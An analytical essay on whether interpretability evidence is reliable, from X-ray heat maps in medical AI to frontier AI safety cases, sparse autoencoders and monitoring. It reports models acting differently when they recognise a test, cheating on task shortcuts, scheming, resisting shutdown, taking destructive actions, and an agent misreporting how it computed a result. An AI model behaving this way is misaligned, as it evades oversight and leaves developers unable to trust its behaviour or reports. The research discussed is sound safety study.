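The researchers trained a convolutional network and a transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as fluid around the lung, counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

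Both networks had passed the weight-scrambling test, but their Grad-CAM maps often missed the disease. On 520 findings in the Stanford images, the map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

To summarise a map in one number, the researchers measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest:

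$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest fills}}$$

A map with heat spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses: that E would be lower for the same finding at new hospitals, that it would be lower for false alarms than for correct findings, and that adding it to the network's own confidence would help detect errors at new hospitals.

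The prediction about new hospitals was right for the convolutional network when each finding was analyzed separately. E fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose significantly for none. For the transformer, E rose for some findings and fell for others. A change in the maps could therefore alert a hospital that something is different, but it does not show whether the network has become less reliable.

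The table covers the hypotheses about errors. The first two score columns give AUROCs for telling correct findings from false alarms. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and its cut-off. The last column shows the effect of adding E to a detector that combines confidence with how little the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored. The researchers had tuned both versions of the detector on NIH images.

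| Network | Hospital | Confidence | Heat on the chest (E) | Change from adding E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

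E was close to useless except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where confidence still did better. Adding E never helped noticeably, and the margins of error rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any hospital. The same was true for findings that the networks had missed.

Adding E made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between heat and correctness was the reverse of the one the detector had learned at the NIH. Among NIH findings reported with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector counted concentrated heat against a finding. In Hanoi, findings with concentrated heat were more likely to be correct. The relation at the NIH was very weak, however, so the reversal was not dramatic. Within each type of finding, E was close to uninformative at both hospitals, so most of the change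 probably came from which types the network reported and how often each was wrong. LIME and SHAP maps of smaller samples shifted in the same direction, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

Confidence was a modest guide to which findings were false alarms, but a more dependable one than how concentrated the heat maps were. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting findings by heat map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

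The main weakness of the study is that E is crude. It counts heat anywhere on the chest as plausible, so a map that highlights the heart when the network reports a collapsed lung could score well. A radiologist would notice this, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists. Their results were negative except when they retuned the detector with labelled images from each new hospital. E then helped to find diseases that the networks had missed, raising the AUROC by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford and, for the convolutional network, by 0.024 in Hanoi. But adjusting the network's cut-off would be a better and more direct use of labelled images. At Stanford, the convolutional network found less than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) with its NIH cut-off, although it still ranked patients well.

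The claim that a heatmap highlighting the relevant part of the body indicates a correct prediction is *contradicted* for these networks. Chapagai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zain and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion from the Hanoi images alone. The cross-hospital result was *never retested*, but the code and the trained convolutional and transformer networks are public.

### Why a class activation map repeats the score

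For some networks, a little algebra shows why a heat map is a poor check on the prediction. The convolutional network in this study ends with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map Aᵏ with its average over the Z positions of the grid. The class score z is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant b. A class activation map, the older method behind CheXNet's heat maps, uses the same weights wₖ without averaging first, so it has a value M at each position p:

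$$z = b + \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p\Big), \qquad M_p = \sum_k w_k A^k_p$$

Adding up the map over all positions therefore gives back the score:

$$\sum_p M_p = \sum_k w_k \sum_p A^k_p = Z\,(z - b)$$

Take a grid of two by two positions with two feature maps, weights of 3 and −1, and b = 0.5.

| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Heat (3 × map 1 − map 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
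| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score is 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.5. The heat adds up to 8, which is 4 × (2.5 − 0.5). Swapping the top left and bottom right values in both feature maps moves the hottest point to the opposite corner but doesn't change the averages, so the score is still 2.5 and the heat still adds up to 8.

A doctor who sees a high score and then a map with a lot of heat is therefore seeing the same evidence twice, because both come from the same features and weights. If the network mistakes the end of a rib for a tumour, the mistake raises the score and puts heat on the rib. In a network of this design, Grad-CAM gives the same map divided by Z, with the negative values set to zero. The score no longer determines the map's total (3 in this example), but the map still isn't independent evidence.

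The map adds location, which the score does not contain. Algebra alone could not rule out that location helps to catch errors, but the experiment showed that it hardly did, probably because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence that also lies in the chest. The identity does not apply to the transformer, which has no pooling step of this kind, but its maps were no better at revealing errors.

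### What clinicians do with explanations

A person might still use a map in ways that a single number cannot measure. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. These clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was to judge two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations.

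| Help from the model | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Evidently, an explanation can reveal a fault without leading the user to reject the prediction.

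Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the harm, but their data leave this uncertain. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations could therefore have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it, though the trial does rule out that they prevented all of it.

The main contrary result comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. Hatherley and colleagues stress that the radiologists who saw heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. In the journal version of their paper, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, they accept that explanations may not reliably expose shortcuts but maintain that explanations can still help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The two trials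 may have had different results because radiologists are better than other clinicians at judging whether a highlighted area makes sense, or because Jabbour and colleagues used a model with a systematic bias. No trial seems to have varied both the clinicians' specialty and the model's bias.

Other studies mostly find small effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions alone raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.34). *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested clinicians on recognising genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions lowered their confidence slightly more when they saw explanations, but the margins of error were large.

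*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 CT images when they saw Grad-CAM maps. However, they always assessed each scan first without the map and then with it, so the effect of the map cannot be separated from the effect of looking twice.

The format of an explanation may also matter. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the wrong diagnoses across all formats tested, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. But the physicians saw only one correct and one incorrect prediction in each format, so an unusually difficult case could have made a format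 look worse than it is.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. The review also found reports of over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. The claim that explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors *held in part*. The best support came from radiologists reading familiar kinds of image.

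## How frontier AI safety cases use interpretability

Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, examine a model's internal activity and cite what they find when they argue that the model is safe enough to release. They do this because they worry that a model could behave well in every test while pursuing a hidden aim. Hospitals can check a diagnostic model against diagnoses that doctors later confirm, but a hidden aim might leave no comparable record to check against.

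### Claim, argument and evidence

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, health services and the armed forces later used them too. In a safety case, engineers state a claim about a system, divide it into narrower claims, and support each one with evidence. They also have to give an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for AI safety cases that leaves out the argument and places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks.

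Developers who use an interpretability finding in a safety case must justify the inference from the finding to the safety claim. For example, they might identify a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deception, see no sign of it during a test, and conclude that the model was not deceiving anyone. To support that conclusion, they have to show that the pattern tracks deception itself and not just discussion of deception, and that the model could not deceive people without the pattern appearing.

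In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and three colleagues sorted arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later built on their work. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths; that safeguards would stop it; that it can be trusted not to try; or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Ordinary tests can support the argument from inability. Once a model is too capable for that argument, its developer needs to know what it would do when nobody is testing it, and evidence from the model's internals becomes more valuable.

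The most ambitious use of interpretability is to support the claim that a model has no hidden aim. A more modest use is to check behavioural tests, for example by finding out whether the model recognised them as tests. Developers can also use interpretability as one of several safeguards, such as a low-compute monitor that flags suspicious activity for closer study.

How much a second kind of evidence adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Let M mean that the model has a hidden aim, B that it passes the behavioural tests, and I that an internal analysis finds nothing wrong. Then

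$$\frac{P(M\mid B,I)}{P(\neg M\mid B,I)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(B\mid M)}{P(B\mid \neg M)}\times\frac{P(I\mid M,B)}{P(I\mid \neg M,B)}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim before testing, and that behavioural tests and internal analysis each miss one hidden aim in five and never raise a false alarm. If the two checks fail independently, a model that passes both has a 0.4% chance of having a hidden aim. If the internal analysis misses exactly what the behavioural tests miss, the chance is 2.2%, the same as with behavioural tests alone. The second case is a real possibility because researchers often label internal activity by the kind of text that triggers it, so they may be able to recognise inside the model only the kinds of misbehaviour they already know from outside.

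### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic tried out this kind of reasoning in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models more dangerous than the ones it had at the time. One sketch relied on interpretability, one on controls that would catch or block sabotage, and one on the incentives that training gives a model. All three were hypothetical and depended on research that had not yet succeeded.

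A chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form as a safety case for models already in use. In it, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. Claim 3 is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely", and Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims.

| Claim | Basis | How likely Anthropic considers the misalignment |
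|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Interpretability probably supports Claim 3.4, because Anthropic's alignment assessments combine behavioural tests with analyses of internal activity. None of the four judgements is stronger than "unlikely", so "very unlikely" must come from combining them, which is sound to the extent that they are independent. But Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models partly by similar assessments, so a fault those assessments cannot detect would weaken both Claim 3.1 and Claim 3.4.

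The evidence for Claim 3 matters even more because the safeguards behind it are weaker. Anthropic claims that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts (Claim 5), but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is unknown and pervasive (Claim 6). One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

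Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the independent evaluator METR, reviewed the chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Such a review can test whether the argument is coherent, but it does not retest the internal evidence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, had a similarly limited aim. It compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability but did not evaluate the models.

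That summer, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It said that recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic kept the rating at low three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agreed with that rating but complained that such judgements come down to "vibes" once the data are in.

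### What developers find inside their models

A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model, and Anthropic's cards contain much of the published evidence about the internals of frontier models. The best-known example is in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in a set of tests, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its internal activity that accompanied this recognition, and when they subtracted them as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

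Because this test intervened on the model, it is stronger evidence than a reading of internal activity alone. It showed that the 0% score depended partly on something the model could lose outside the laboratory. The true rate may not be 8%, however, because subtracting a direction may disturb a network in other ways, much as a blank rectangle disturbs an X-ray classifier. The result therefore has to be compared with the effect of subtracting irrelevant directions.

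Anthropic took the approach further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced in 2026 as its most capable model to date. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of additional network that others had used to look for concepts in chest X-ray models, on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its units, usually called features, had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to identify the features that mattered most for a given action. Sayhan Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that they also looked for unstated awareness of being tested, and suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

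Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. This finding helps distinguish a model that misunderstands the rules from one that represents them and breaks them anyway. However, a unit labelled "guilt" or "transgression" might respond to the topic of rule-breaking, which is present whenever a model deletes files it should not touch, rather than to the model's awareness that it is breaking a rule.

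Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so findings about one are generally relevant to the other. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

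Taken at face value, more than two-fifths of the audit describes how the model acts when it thinks somebody is checking. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the card hardly helps readers correct for this, because it gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is strong, because a judge's opinion that a state influenced a choice is an interpretation, and the suppression experiments on earlier models show that Anthropic knows how to test such an interpretation.

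An outside experiment suggests a possible direction for the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, done over a few days in a single environment, very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a hint about how to behave. But the experiment required no access to the models' internals, and it measured the quantity that cheema found missing from the card.

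In these examples, internal evidence mostly made developers less confident, either by casting doubt on a good score or by showing that an action was worse than it looked. Confirming a fault is easier than ruling one out, as in audits of medical models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety arguments that rest on models' behaviour rather than on interpretability. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason, before acting, about a set of rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that a developer would not approve of. Feakins and colleagues describe the outcome as an implicit argument for reduced risk, because the rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. There was also evidence that models schemed less when they believed they were being tested, so some of the fall may not carry over to ordinary use.

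Google DeepMind's safety case, also from 2025, rests on models' inability to scheme effectively. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues gave models five tests of whether they could get around oversight and eleven of how well they understood their own situation. No model showed a worrying level of either ability, and the researchers argued that a model that fails such tests is very unlikely to be able to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about a model's aims, but it no longer applies once models start to pass the tests.

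### How much should interpretability have to prove?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the most ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI and aimed for methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared interpretability to a test set. Developers train a model to behave well using other methods, then look inside to see whether the training worked. On this analogy, they must not also train the model to satisfy the scan, for the same reason they do not train on test images. When researchers did this with X-ray networks, retraining them until the heat maps looked right, the maps improved but the networks often still relied on the shortcut.

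Amodei could cite one encouraging experiment, in which Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural probing and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The result shows that such access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. The teams also knew that there was something to find, an advantage that people looking for unsuspected shortcuts in medical models do not have.

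Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has given up on proving that a model is aligned. Its members consider interpretability good at producing unexpected qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". They would use it to explain single incidents, which they call "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, for instance, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. In the team's first case study, a model resisted being shut down. The researchers read its written reasoning and varied its instructions, and didn't need to examine the network's internals. The resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that a shutdown took priority, which suggests that the model had been confused.

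The team also wants researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that resemble the eventual goal closely enough to give useful feedback. This protects researchers from methods that only produce attractive pictures, but a proxy can stop resembling the goal without anyone noticing. Of the uses of interpretability in a safety case, the team has dropped the claim about hidden aims and kept the other two. It values internal methods as "decorrelated tools", and the calculation above illustrates why decorrelation matters.

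Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety assurance, argue that AI developers mostly justify a model after they have built it, by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step. They want a safety case to start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model, with evidence about each stage. Their example safety case, on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, divides the evidence into development, deployment and post-deployment. A safety case that merely ratifies a decision is "paper safety". They see the same worry in a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason.

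The comparison with engines is limited because engineers understand how engines fail, and so know which design decisions prevent failure. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which training decisions prevent hidden aims, so a safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model than it would for an aircraft engine. Anthropic's August argument also partly addresses the critics' objection, since Claims 3.2 and 3.3 concern training.

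Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that the person who signs a safety decision may not understand the system. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but when time is short and AI drafts the documents, a coherent case may no longer prove that anyone does. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and do not understand, and show that they can explain their understanding, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

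They tried this method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code, starting from Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. The exercise led them to change both the system and the argument for its safety, which suggests that the method has some use. They devised tests of understanding, but no decision-maker took them. They also found that developers do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build into their own.

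They borrow from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea of a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that is untrue but close enough for the purpose. Their method requires a safety case to identify its simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. This suits interpretability well, because the list of concepts that a sparse autoencoder produces is such a simplification. Researchers have started to test whether it is true enough.

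### Retests of sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder means adjusting a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, and the strengths aᵢ with which they appear in a layer's activity h, to minimise

$$\Big\|\,h - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where the first term measures what the description leaves out and the second penalises using many directions at once. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest directions. Nothing in either design refers to what the model does with the activity. Many dictionaries may also do about equally well, just as many clinical models may fit the same patients.

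In 2025, Paulo and Belrose ran the equivalent of a retraining check in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They kept the language model and text the same, changed only the autoencoder's random initialization, and matched each unit in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other. For dictionaries of about 131,000 units trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model, only 30% of the units appeared in both. The pattern held across three language models, two text collections and several autoencoder designs. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than those that kept only the k strongest directions.

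Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a complete list of what the model uses. The claim that sparse autoencoders recover one true set of features is *contradicted*. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may be harmless, since one can have a single unit for legal documents where another has separate units for contracts and court rulings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) that the instability is partly due to poor training choices. With better choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched units, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. An average similarity is not comparable with the share of units that match, so the two results conflict less sharply than they seem to.

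In a safety case, the instability weakens negative findings most. Even if no unit for deception was active during a test, a dictionary trained from another random start might have contained one that was. A positive finding is more robust because researchers can suppress the unit and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether readable units show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on language models of several sizes with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had drawn heat maps for scrambled networks. An automated system described each unit from examples of the text that activated it, then tested whether the description predicted which other text would activate it. The units from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

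Some of the structure in text remains after a network with random weights processes it, so a unit can respond reliably to a particular word even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues accept the objection that trained models also have units for abstract ideas, which random ones should lack. In a later version of the paper, they recommend measuring how abstract the units are and routinely including a random network for comparison. The inference from readable units to learned computation is *contradicted* as a general rule. The units in a particular system card may still be meaningful, since a label such as "strategic manipulation" is much more abstract than a single word, but a good score from an automated labeller is not enough to establish what such a unit does.

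In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether autoencoder units were useful for detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. They compared the units with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A single autoencoder unit was not enough. A combination of about 20 units worked on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

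The probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's description of the activity instead of the activity itself, which suggests that the description discards relevant information. As a result, the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it supplies labelled examples of the fault, which a probe needs and an auditor looking for an unsuspected fault would not have. Google DeepMind still lists sparse autoencoders among the methods for generating hypotheses, which other methods then have to verify.

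Interpretability researchers now acknowledge these results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list instability across random starts among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the faults that behavioural tests miss, which are the kind that claims like Anthropic's Claim 3 address.

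### Back to single neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they believed individual neurons were hard to interpret. On the standard view, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated ones. Work from 2026 challenges this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

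If this is right, developers could avoid one source of instability. Neurons are part of the model, so finding them doesn't require training a second network, and two teams that study the same model will at least study the same units. Retraining the model could still produce different neurons, as it produced different heat maps for brain scans, but a safety case concerns one particular model.

Both findings are narrower than they may sound. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative still passes. The finding also concerns only a neuron's main job, so the neuron may have minor ones. Anthropic's result is about concepts that occur together, and a neuron could satisfy it while meaning one thing in a legal contract and another in a recipe. No independent group seems to have retested either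 finding so far. An obvious retest would repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. If neurons looked equally tidy there, their tidiness would be no better evidence of learning than the units that Heap and colleagues found.

Knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to support the claim that a model has no hidden aim. An aim might depend on thousands of neurons that each do something harmless, such as tracking who is reading the conversation or whether a task is a test. Developers would have to explain how the neurons work together, then intervene on them to check that the explanation correctly predicts what the model does.

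## How far the clinical record applies to frontier AI

Outside researchers have retested few interpretability findings about frontier models, so a reviewer judging a safety case may look to medicine for a longer record. That record is useful to the extent that the retested medical claims are typical and the two fields are alike.

### How many explanations anyone tests

Many medical models come with no explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it reviewed included one, usually a Grad-CAM map or something similar.

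Researchers who do offer explanations often support them only with examples. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced ways of explaining models, all from leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers (33%) relied entirely on examples that looked convincing, although that share was falling. While 58% included a quantitative test, only 22% included a study with users, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field. Most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two properties of the explanation. Among the most common was agreement with existing knowledge, which is a measure of plausibility.

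*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with user studies much lower, at 0.7%. The researchers searched for papers with keywords that suggested human testing, found that 54% of 237 relevant papers reported such testing, and calculated those papers' share of the whole literature on explainable AI. This method misses papers that tested users without using the keywords, and the 22% comes from selective conferences, so the true share is probably in between.

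Newer reviews of medical imaging are no more encouraging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 studies, of which 56 checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation highlighted a sensible part of the anatomy. The review counted no studies that tested faithfulness, but two reported ablation experiments, which remove something and measure the effect, so that count depends partly on how the reviewers defined a test. Only two of the 61 models had external validation.

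In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies. Five judged their explanations only by appearance, seven measured them on their own data, and two checked them on data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) found that researchers seldom measured the quality of their heat maps, and warned that negative results may be missing from the published literature.

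The well-known retests of tokens, rulers and blood tests are therefore exceptions, partly because medical research is hard to repeat. *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019.

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released their code | about 21% | about 39% | about 48% |
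| Used public data | about 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Used several datasets | about 23% | about 80% | about 58% |
| Reported how much results varied | about 44% | about 21% | about 32% |

Health papers did best on the last measure, which helps readers judge whether a result would hold if the model were retrained. But outsiders cannot rerun an analysis without its code or data, and a model tested on only one dataset may have learned something specific to that dataset.

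Even with public data, a study may be hard to repeat. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to repeat 28 studies that predicted deaths from the MIMIC intensive-care records. In more than half, the number of patients selected differed from the original by over 25%, because the papers had not clearly described whom they included. If a retester then gets a different explanation, the original claim may be wrong, or the patients may be different.

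### Why contradictions give no failure rate

The number of contradicted claims does not show what percentage of explanations fail. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reports a similar count for data leakage, which gives a model information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They call this "a lower bound", since most of the 22 had checked only the text of the studies and not the code. They do not turn it into a rate, because the studies do not come from one coherent sample.

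The failure rate among retested explanations can differ greatly from the rate among all published explanations. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 explanations, and others retest 20 and contradict 12. The failure rate among the retested explanations is 60%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.2%, if every untested explanation is right, to 99.2%, if they are all wrong. Retesters tend to choose claims that are famous or look suspicious, which could make the 60% too high. But they may also leave failed retests unpublished or be unable to get the data, which could make it too low. It is also unclear what to count, because a single experiment on a heat-map method can cast doubt on thousands of published maps.

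To estimate how often findings replicate, researchers would have to retest a random sample of them. Transparent Replications does this in psychology, choosing recent papers at random from top journals so that the results reflect the state of the field. Nobody seems to have done the same for explanations of medical models.

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, the one figure resembling a failure rate comes from *The Story is Not the Science* by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026). They built an AI system that reruns the code behind interpretability research and tried it on 30 projects, over 90% of which had at least one reproducibility failure. However, AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a checklist item counted as failed if any one of three runs failed it. Many failures were mundane, such as missing software packages.

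In a more serious failure, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between a proposed mechanism and the model's behaviour, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had calculated its figure on only some of the examples. The new value supported the claim more strongly, but the agent had not used quite the method it reported.

### Reasons to expect the same problems

The medical record could still be a guide to frontier AI if the causes of failure are the same, and there are good reasons to think some of them are. Researchers in both fields often accept an explanation because it makes sense, and they usually have no record of the true mechanism to compare it with. They also validate their methods on planted faults, then rely on those methods to find faults that nobody suspects. With medical images, explanations were much more reliable for confirming planted shortcuts than for revealing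 unknown ones.

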